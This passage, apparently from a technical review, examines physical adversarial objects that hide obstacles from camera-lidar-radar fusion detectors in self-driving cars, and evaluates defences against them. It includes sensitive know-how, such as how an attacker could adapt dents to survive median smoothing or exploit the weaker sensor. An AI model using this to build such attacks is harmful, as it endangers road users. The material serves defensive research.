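Zhu and colleagues don't report a road test with plain boards of the same size. Their simulated control with random locations partly makes up for this, but it doesn't test whether the pattern and the foil matter outdoors. A plain board in the same place might be enough to fool the lidar, since the board's properties other than location matter so little.

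The test also can't show how the vehicle would respond to the boards themselves, because the team counted only detections of the sedan and PointPillars reports only the kinds of object it was trained to find. The boards and drones return lidar points, and a system that treats any unexplained cluster ahead as an obstacle might brake for them.

The detectors were also several years old by 2024. In simulation on KITTI, the team tested the boards on newer systems with learned fusion. The detection rate fell from 100% to 8% for BEVFusion and from 100% to 10% for HD-FPNet, a cascaded detector that uses camera, lidar and radar. These newer systems have not been tested with the boards on the road.

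Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much BEVFusion relies on each sensor. They changed only the boards' locations to represent an attack on the lidar, and only their colours to represent an attack on the camera. They attribute 81% of the effect to the lidar and 19% to the camera, which agrees with Cui and colleagues' finding that BEVFusion was easier to fool through its point clouds. But some of the 81% is probably due to the camera, because Zhu and colleagues' own measurements show that a board's location affects the camera network at least as much as the lidar network.

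## Defences tested against these objects

Researchers have mainly tested defences that alter the sensor data before detection or retrain the detectors. Some of these defences cut the attack's success rate sharply, but the papers rarely make clear whether the attacker could compute a new object with the defence in place.

### Altering the sensor data

Cao and colleagues tried four ways of disrupting the cone's computed pattern before the data reached the newest Apollo pair:

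- Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to fewer levels. A camera pixel normally has 256 levels per colour, and the team tried between 32 and 2. They also rounded the lidar values.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel or lidar point with the median of its neighbourhood.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail from the image.
- An autoencoder, a neural network trained here on ordinary KITTI images, compresses the image and rebuilds it, ideally without the adversarial pattern.

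The team applied the last two defences only to the image, which is a fair test because the attack fails if either detector finds the cone.

Rounding can erase a dent's shading or exaggerate it. With eight levels, brightnesses of 0.60 and 0.56 both become 0.57, but 0.80 and 0.74 become 0.86 and 0.71. Strengthening the settings of all four methods eventually raised the attack's success rate, as the data became so poor that neither detector could find even an ordinary cone.

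Median smoothing worked best, lowering the attack's success rate to 66% without reducing detection of the ordinary cone. That result came from the best of 25 settings tried on the same attack, so it may slightly overstate the method's effectiveness. The team also checked for reduced detection only on the cone, and a wide smoothing window could plausibly make small or distant obstacles harder to detect.

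The attacker didn't adapt to the defence in this test. Suppose the software replaces each pixel with the median of the five-by-five square around it, and the cone's dents produce a dark stripe one pixel wide. The stripe fills only five of the 25 pixels, so the median takes the brightness of the surrounding surface and the stripe disappears. A stripe three pixels wide fills 15 of the 25 and survives. If the attacker includes this smoothing in the simulation, narrow stripes will no longer lower the camera's score, and the optimization will favour wider ones. At seven metres, for a camera with a 700-pixel focal length, the stripes would have to be three centimetres wide instead of one.

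An attacker who ignores the defence succeeds 66% of the time, and one who takes it into account should do at least as well. The recomputed cone might still do worse than the original did without smoothing, because the attacker has fewer patterns to choose from. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass all four methods, and leave testing such attacks with MSF-ADV to future work.

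Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can still get usable gradients by treating the rounded value as equal to the original. MSF-ADV already uses a similar approximation for the occupancy of a grid cell.

### Retraining on adversarial objects

Cao and colleagues also retrained YOLOv3, the camera network from Autoware.AI, with adversarial benches added to its training images. They couldn't retrain Apollo's networks because Baidu hasn't released the training data. They labelled each adversarial bench with the detector's result for an ordinary bench rendered in the same place.

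This technique, data augmentation, reduced the attack's success rate to 69%, compared with 100% for the bench in the main experiments. The retrained system still detected the ordinary bench every time. The paper doesn't say whether the team computed new adversarial benches against the retrained network. If they reused the old ones, the network may have learned to recognize those shapes, and a new bench could succeed more often.

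Adversarial training goes further by generating objects against the network while it learns. The aim is to find network parameters *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of E[max over objects of *L*(*F*(*x*; *θ*), *y*)].

Here *F* is the detector, *x* is the sensor data with the object inserted, *y* is the correct set of boxes and *L* is the detection error. The inner maximization finds the object that causes the largest error in the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to reduce that error.

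The inner search makes this training require a lot of computation. If training takes 100,000 steps and each new object takes 1,000 rounds to compute, the program has to render and test objects 100 million times. Cao and colleagues therefore started from a random shape at each step and improved it for only two rounds. After more than 900 passes through the training data, the attack's success rate had fallen only to 95%. They suspect that two rounds were too few to produce effective objects, so the network had little to learn from.

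Tu, Li and colleagues found a better compromise for their roof object with free adversarial training, which keeps modifying one object throughout instead of starting again. The program updates the object five times for each update to the detector. In the example above, that would take 500,000 rounds instead of 100 million. The method suits a universal object particularly well, because a shape that hides cars in one batch of training scenes is already a good starting point for the next.

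They then added feature denoising to the image-processing part of the network. After each main block of layers, an extra block averages the features at each location with features elsewhere in the image, giving more weight to similar ones. If a disturbance raises one location's value to 5 while three similar locations have values near 1, an equal average of the four is about 2, so the disturbance has less influence on later layers.

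The table gives their results on XENITH. "Any success" also counts attempts that caused a false detection.

| Defence | Cars hidden | Any success | Average precision without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 49.8% | 84.6% |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 49.6% | 84.5% |
| Free adversarial training | 7.8% | 15.0% | About 84.1% |
| The same with feature denoising | 3.6% | 10.8% | 84.0% |

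JPEG compression gave almost no protection. Tu, Li and colleagues suggest that an object optimized for many positions and angles doesn't depend on the fine detail that compression removes. The result is convincing even though the attack wasn't adapted to the defence, since a defence that fails against such an attack is unlikely to do better against one designed to beat it.

Adversarial training worked far better and reduced normal performance only slightly. With denoising, the object hid 3.6% of cars, fewer than the 5.1% that random meshes hid from the undefended detector. Average precision is also a more informative check than whether the detector still finds one ordinary bench, because it accounts for false alarms.

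Another point in its favour is that the training included an adapting attacker. But Tu, Li and colleagues don't say whether they computed a new object against the finished detector. A stronger test would be to freeze the detector and run the full optimization from several starting shapes, including some outside the size limits used in training. The team warns that the protection may not extend to kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

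### Why false detections were harder to remove

Together, the two measures cut the share of hidden cars by more than 90%, but they lowered the false-detection rate only from 11.8% to 7.5%. The lower rate is still well above the 4.2% measured with random meshes on the undefended detector.

Tu, Li and colleagues blame the way distant lidar points pick up image features from the roof object. Retraining can teach the network to ignore the object's colours and shape, but it doesn't change which pixel the software assigns to each lidar point. A distant point may also pick up features of the car beneath the object, and the network can't simply learn to ignore these because they are real evidence of a car.

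This explanation is plausible, but the team doesn't report how many of the remaining false detections were far away. They suggest that fusion networks should use geometry, surrounding context and the time of each lidar measurement when matching points with pixels. In 2026, Khan and colleagues still listed the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap.

### Making important locations matter less

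Zhu and colleagues designed a defence against their own foil-covered boards, which work mainly because of where they are. The defence retrains the detectors so that objects at those locations have less influence. It adds a term to the usual training loss:

*L*def = Σ *S*(*P*).

*P* is a set of locations around a car, and *S*(*P*) measures how much objects there affect detection. If boards at one set of locations lower the car's confidence score from 0.9 to 0.2, that set adds much more to the loss than a set that lowers the score only to 0.85.

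To find the locations, the team first trained the system normally. They then probed many random sets of locations around 6,851 vehicles from half of the KITTI training data and kept the sets with a large effect. Retraining with the extra term reduced the attack's success rate in simulation from 94% to 50%. Without an attack, the system still found every target car. That figure doesn't count false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detectors reported more cars that weren't there.

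Zhu and colleagues consider 50% still high. The figure may also be optimistic, because the procedure chooses the important locations by probing the original system. Retraining could make the detectors less sensitive at those locations but leave them vulnerable elsewhere, and an attacker might find the new locations by probing the retrained system. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether they repeated the search after retraining.

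### Removing the object from the point cloud

*An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a lidar-only defence that leaves the detector unchanged and is designed to delete the attacker's object from the lidar data. It relies on the car still returning its own laser points when a roof object or nearby boards hide it from the detector.

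The software first removes the road surface from the point cloud and groups the remaining points in the lane ahead. If it finds a cluster where the detector reports nothing, it slows the car down and starts a search. It places three boxes within the cluster, deletes the points inside them and runs the detector again. If the detector now reports a car, the deleted points probably came from an adversarial object.

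Each box needs six coordinates, so the search covers 18 numbers. A small neural network proposes them and learns from a reward,

*R* = *C* + *αI* − *βV*,

where *C* is the detector's confidence that there is a car, *I* is the boxes' overlap with areas whose removal helped earlier in the search, and *V* is the boxes' total volume. *α* and *β* set the weights of the last two terms. Without the penalty on volume, the boxes could grow until they deleted the car as well. After a successful search, the software applies the same boxes to the next three point clouds and confirms the attack if the car appears in at least two.

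The team tested the search on KITTI frames in which an attack had hidden a car from PIXOR. The table gives the share of these frames in which the defence found the car again.

| Attack | 40–45 m | 50–55 m | 60–65 m | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards held near the car by drones | 85.5% | 91.1% | 95.6% | 2.6–3.4 s |
| Ball that triggers a flaw planted during training | 87.5% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 3.8–5.1 s |
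| The 2020 roof object of Tu, Ren and colleagues | 83.3% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 4.0–4.6 s |
| A later roof object designed for physical robustness | 90.0% | 94.4% | 96.7% | 3.6–3.8 s |

In tests with a real 32-beam lidar and a parked Ford sedan, the defence detected the car in 81% to 89% of attacked frames across three locations. The attacks used ordinary items such as cardboard, foil-wrapped paper balls and a cargo bag, not an object with a computed shape.

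In a comparison using the boards and the ball, retraining the detector with 100 examples of each attack recovered the car only about 10% of the time. That looks much worse than the result of Tu, Li and colleagues, but it is weak evidence against adversarial training in general because the comparison used a fixed set of examples instead of an object that kept changing during training.

The search time limits how fast the car can go. For a car starting 50 to 55 metres from the hidden car at 15 miles per hour, the team estimated that 24.6 metres would remain once the defence had confirmed the drone attack, which implies a delay of about 4.2 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car that didn't slow down would cover 56 metres in that time and reach the obstacle before the defence confirmed the attack. In a CARLA simulation at 20 miles per hour, the defence confirmed the attack about 25 metres from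 the obstacle and the car changed lanes. Without the defence, the detector found the obstacle only at about 11 metres and the car crashed.

The team checked for false alarms with only one object, a roadside billboard in the simulator, and the search reported no car in any of 30 frames. Even if the frames were independent, this result would not rule out a false-alarm rate of about 10%. More varied objects would be a better test, since each search gives the detector many altered point clouds in which it might mistakenly find a car.

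The method is also poorly suited to the MSF-ADV cone. Deleting a roof object leaves the car to be detected, but the cone is both the adversarial object and the obstacle. The first stage might flag the cone's points, but deleting them would leave nothing to detect. For the joint roof attacks, the defence might restore the lidar detector's result under rule-based fusion, but it wouldn't remove the object from the image, and the image influenced MMF and EPNet more than the lidar data did.

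Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use an existing method and no more objects than necessary. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that redundant objects could make the earlier defence less effective. For example, if any one of four well-separated balls is enough to hide the car, deleting three of them with three small boxes leaves the car hidden. Adding boxes isn't a simple solution, because in the 2024 tests the detection rate rose and then fell as the number of boxes increased from one to five, probably because the extra boxes started to delete the car's own points.

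The 2025 defence replaces the slow search with a generative model, a neural network that identifies and removes the suspicious points. Zhang and colleagues report high detection rates with little delay, and they make no assumption about the number of objects. The defence covers only lidar. Their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector, but they don't say whether the attacker also knows the generative model. An attacker who knew both could look for an object that hides the car and whose points the generative model doesn't remove.

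## What the attacks show about fusion as a security measure

The security claim for fusion is that if an attacker leaves at least one source alone, some fusion rule can use that source to detect the obstacle or the attack. The MSF-ADV cone doesn't refute this claim, because it left neither source alone. Both of Apollo's detectors missed the cone in every frame of the collision simulation.

Fusion is useful as a defence only if at least one detector usually still works during an attack. The cone shows that this is unsafe to assume, at least for Apollo, because one dented surface defeated both detectors.

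### Why the miss rates don't multiply

The usual argument for redundancy is based on multiplying failure rates. Suppose the camera detector and the lidar detector each miss 5% of ordinary cones, and a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. They would then both miss the same cone 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or one cone in 400, compared with one in 20 for either detector alone.

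The general formula is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(camera misses) × *P*(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed).

If two detectors each miss 5% of cones and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of cones. Even without an attacker, the share of one detector's missed cones that the other also misses is probably above 5%, since distance and fog make a cone harder for both to find. If that share is 30%, both detectors miss 1.5% of cones, six times as many.

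An attacker who designs a cone to fool both detectors pushes its chance of being missed by each detector towards 1. Suppose one cone in 100 is adversarial and both detectors always miss it. Each detector's overall miss rate rises only from 5% to 5.95%. Multiplying the new rates gives 0.35%, but the share of cones that both detectors miss is actually 1.25%. Someone testing the detectors separately would notice little change, although shared misses had become five times as common. The 1.25% is also an average over all cones, and the risk of a shared miss is 100% for a car on the road where the attacker has placed the adversarial cone.

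Zhu and colleagues' road test with foil-covered boards illustrates this. Without the boards, the camera missed the target car in 1% of frames and the lidar missed it in 3%, so multiplication predicts that both would miss it in 0.03%. With the boards, all three detectors, including the radar, missed it at once in 90% of frames. Their separate miss rates were 93%, 96% and 100%, which multiply to 89%. Multiplication therefore works well enough here with rates from the attacked car, but it is a mistake to use rates for ordinary objects to estimate the risk from an object designed to be missed.

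### Working sensors and failing detectors

The camera and the lidar work normally throughout the attack. The failure comes when the two networks turn the sensors' readings into lists of obstacles. At seven metres, a metre-high cone is 100 pixels tall in an image from a camera with a 700-pixel focal length. The beams of the KITTI lidar are about 0.4 degrees apart, so close to 20 rows of points land on the cone, with or without the dents.

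Lidar spoofing makes the sensor's reading false, but in the simulated crashes both sensors provided reliable information and the car still hit the cone.

A rule that merges the two finished lists can't recover the cone because neither list contains it, but a different program could still find it because the evidence remains in the image and the point cloud. For example, retraining MMF on adversarial roof objects greatly reduced the share of hidden cars without any change to the sensors.

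A second lidar that feeds the same network from nearly the same position may add little protection, while a different detector running on the existing lidar might add more. How much more depends on how many weaknesses the two detectors share. In the toy car experiments, about 75% of transfer attacks succeeded, which suggests that Apollo's and Autoware.AI's networks share many weaknesses.

### Checking for anything solid in the lane

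One reply to the attack is that a car can avoid a cone without recognising it. A simple program could estimate the road surface from the lidar points and brake for any group of points that rises more than, say, 30 centimetres above it. Denting the cone would not defeat this rule, because each vertex can move at most two centimetres up or down. Even if the top dropped and the base rose, a metre-high cone would still be at least 96 centimetres high.

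This reasoning applies only to a fixed geometric rule. Apollo's lidar network estimates the probability that each cell of a grid belongs to an obstacle, which is close to a learned occupancy check, and the cone fooled it. Another network trained to do this might have the same weakness.

A fixed rule is harder to fool in this way, but it is prone to false alarms. If the road ahead slopes upwards by one degree more than the program estimates, its surface 35 metres away is 61 centimetres higher than expected, and the car brakes for the road. Spray and drifting plastic bags can also return laser pulses and cause false alarms. Requiring more points before braking would reduce these, but it could also make the car miss a real cone, which produces only about four rows of points at 35 metres because the KITTI lidar's beams are about 24 centimetres apart at that distance.

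The available evidence doesn't establish how well such a rule would work. Apollo's planning and control software was running in the collision simulation, and no other check active there prevented the crashes. However, Cao and colleagues didn't test whether adding a separate geometric check would stop the car.

The lidar defence that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 comes closer to a test. Its first stage slows the car when the lane contains a cluster of points that the detector hasn't reported. But the published recovery rates also depend on the later search for the adversarial object, and the team tested the defence on hidden cars rather than cones. So the rates don't show how often the first stage alone would catch a cone, or how often it would slow the car unnecessarily.

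Another kind of check compares the sensors with each other. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, propose one for cars with a camera and a radar. For a given spot in the scene, it calculates

*e* = |*d*₁ − *d*₂|/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + *ε*),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances derived from the camera and the radar, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their uncertainties, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the camera network estimates 30 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and the radar measures 10 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5. Then *e* is 20/2.5 = 8, a clear sign that something is wrong. The team suggests comparing the two sensors' maps of occupied space in a similar way.

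They suggest this as future research and haven't tested it. It is also better suited to attacks on one sensor. If an object makes both networks miss it, their outputs agree and the check raises no alarm. To catch the cone, the check would have to use data that hasn't passed through the attacked networks, such as the raw lidar points.

Disagreement between the sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, either. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier ones and trusting the sensor that better matches the prediction. This could work when something disturbs a camera mid-drive. It would be less useful for a cone the detectors missed from the start, because the prediction would also show an empty road.

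### When only one sensor fails

Even when the claim's condition holds, the car may not use a suitable fusion rule. Experiments that disturb only one sensor show how existing systems behave.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Apollo with simulated faults, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position by bumps in the road. They compared each drive with the same drive without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if the fault-free drive had none. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, breaking traffic rules and failing to reach the destination. The table gives the average number of violations over ten runs of 100 scenarios each.

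| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of alignment | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain on the sensor (rain and snow for the lidar) | 10.2 | 85.8 |

Apollo nearly always compensated for a misaligned camera with the help of the lidar, but when the lidar was misaligned, the intact camera almost never prevented a violation. A search algorithm adjusted the faults to cause as much trouble as possible, so these are bad cases rather than typical ones. The team reproduced more than 60% of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0, so they aren't just quirks of the simulator.

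These results also raise doubt about whether one unattacked sensor is enough to keep a fusion system secure. It is enough only if it can provide the information the car needs. A single camera can show an obstacle ahead, but it doesn't measure distance directly. If the lidar gives false distances, there may be no rule that can recover accurate ones from the camera alone.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in camera–radar fusion. They tested five systems on the nuScenes dataset, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth, and disturbed one sensor at a time. They added blur and lens distortion to the camera images. For the radar, they removed points, added false ones or changed the distances.

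Strong vertical motion blur lowered average precision from 0.473 to 0.354 for one detector, CRN, and from 0.363 to 0.272 for the other, RADIANT. Both lost about 25%, although the radar data was intact. Removing 70% of the radar points cost each detector only about 3%. (The undisturbed scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so the relative losses are a better comparison than the scores themselves.)

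At their strongest, all four kinds of motion blur cut both detectors' scores by about 25%. That figure may understate the damage, because the team disturbed only the front camera, one of six in nuScenes. If the scores cover all six views, losing nearly everything in front of the car and keeping the rest would produce roughly the same drop.

Zhou and colleagues explain that camera-radar detectors commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar points, but it also means the detector can't use radar to find an obstacle that the image network has missed. Frustum-PointNet has the same problem with lidar. The study shows that an intact second sensor can be of little use when the software treats it as a supplement to the camera. It didn't use adversarial objects, so it doesn't show how often one would succeed.

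### A safeguard or another way in

Whether a second sensor makes an attack harder depends on how the software combines the readings. If a car brakes whenever either detector reports an obstacle, adding a camera to a lidar can't cause new misses. With learned fusion it can, because a corrupted image can lower a detection score that would have been high from the lidar data alone.

Even so, learned fusion has protected against some attacks. The lidar-only attack on EPNet was hardly more effective than a grey ball, and objects optimized only for lidar hid far fewer cars from MMF than from a lidar-only detector. Fusion also makes attacks harder to design, since the attacker needs to simulate both sensors and know how the system handles both kinds of data.

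However, a single object avoids one of the difficulties that protect fusion against other attacks, because a dent affects both sensors, while a sticker and a laser would have to be coordinated. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of research on attacks against several sensors partly to the need for precise synchronization. That is a good explanation for laser attacks but not for physical objects. In the same survey, they describe physical attacks, including most attacks on fusion, as more accessible and scalable.

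The main evidence against adding a camera comes from the roof object of Tu, Li and colleagues. On XENITH, an object optimized through the image alone hid far more cars from MMF than the 2020 method hid from a detector without a camera. Adding a camera therefore helps an attacker who can print colours.

In other systems, lidar is the weaker input. BEVFusion was easier to fool through its point clouds, and Apollo coped much better with camera faults than with lidar faults. Every system in these results depends more heavily on one sensor in some situations, and an attacker with access to the system can find out which one and concentrate on it.

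Khan and colleagues reject the assumption that fusion is inherently secure. Only seven of the studies in their 2026 survey examine attacks on fusion, and some of those disturb just one sensor. They also found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on a single sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it against that attack. This criticism is fair, because whether fusion stops an attack depends heavily on the fusion method.

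The paper's own demonstration is less convincing. The researchers inserted a pedestrian into a KITTI image and matching points into the lidar data, and the detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. But the detector was PointPillars, which the paper lists among algorithms that process lidar data. If the version they used ignored the image, the false points alone would explain the result. The experiment also created a false obstacle, which is a different problem from hiding a real one.

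### How far the findings apply to current vehicles

Researchers tested the joint attacks on open-source driving systems or research detectors, and in most tests the attacker had full access to the system (a white-box attack). The success rates therefore don't estimate how well the attacks would work on a commercial robotaxi. Khan and colleagues note that academic researchers have little access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles. This secrecy makes white-box attacks harder, but also makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a vehicle would resist them.

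A commercial vehicle may also have more sensors than the systems in these experiments. Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and lidars that cover the same area from different positions, since an object may be harder to optimize for very different viewing angles. The benefit would depend on distance, because the angles differ most when the car is already close to the object. Two lidars on opposite sides of a car 1.8 metres wide would each view a cone seven metres ahead from about seven degrees off the centre line, a little more than the five degrees of rotation in the MSF-ADV optimization. At 25 metres, each would be only two degrees off. An attacker who knew the sensor layout could also include the extra views in the optimization.

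Radar might help more because it measures something different. Cao and colleagues expect it to make the attack harder if the radar detector is robust, but they warn that an object's shape also affects radar and that radar detectors use neural networks too. Later work with the foil-covered boards showed that an attacker can hide a car from all three sensors. A hollow plastic cone may be hard for radar to detect even without foil, since it probably reflects little radar energy. To help, radar must also be able to report an obstacle on its own, which the camera–radar detectors described above don't allow.

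An emergency brake with its own sensor and simple software could provide that independence. The car would stop if either system found an obstacle, so an attacker would have to defeat the brake separately. The cone experiments didn't include such a brake, so they don't show how many of the crashes it would have prevented.

Tracking probably protects more against the roof objects than against the cone, which Apollo never detected in the simulation. Suppose an object hides a car in 43.2% of frames, as the joint attack did on XENITH. Suppose also that the tracker drops a car after six misses in a row, which is the setting Wang and colleagues give for Apollo. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing the car in any given six consecutive frames is 0.432⁶, or about 0.65%, so the tracker would usually keep the car.

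Real frames aren't independent, though. If the object hides some cars in almost every frame and others in hardly any, tracking would do little to help detect the first group. The published averages don't show whether this happens.
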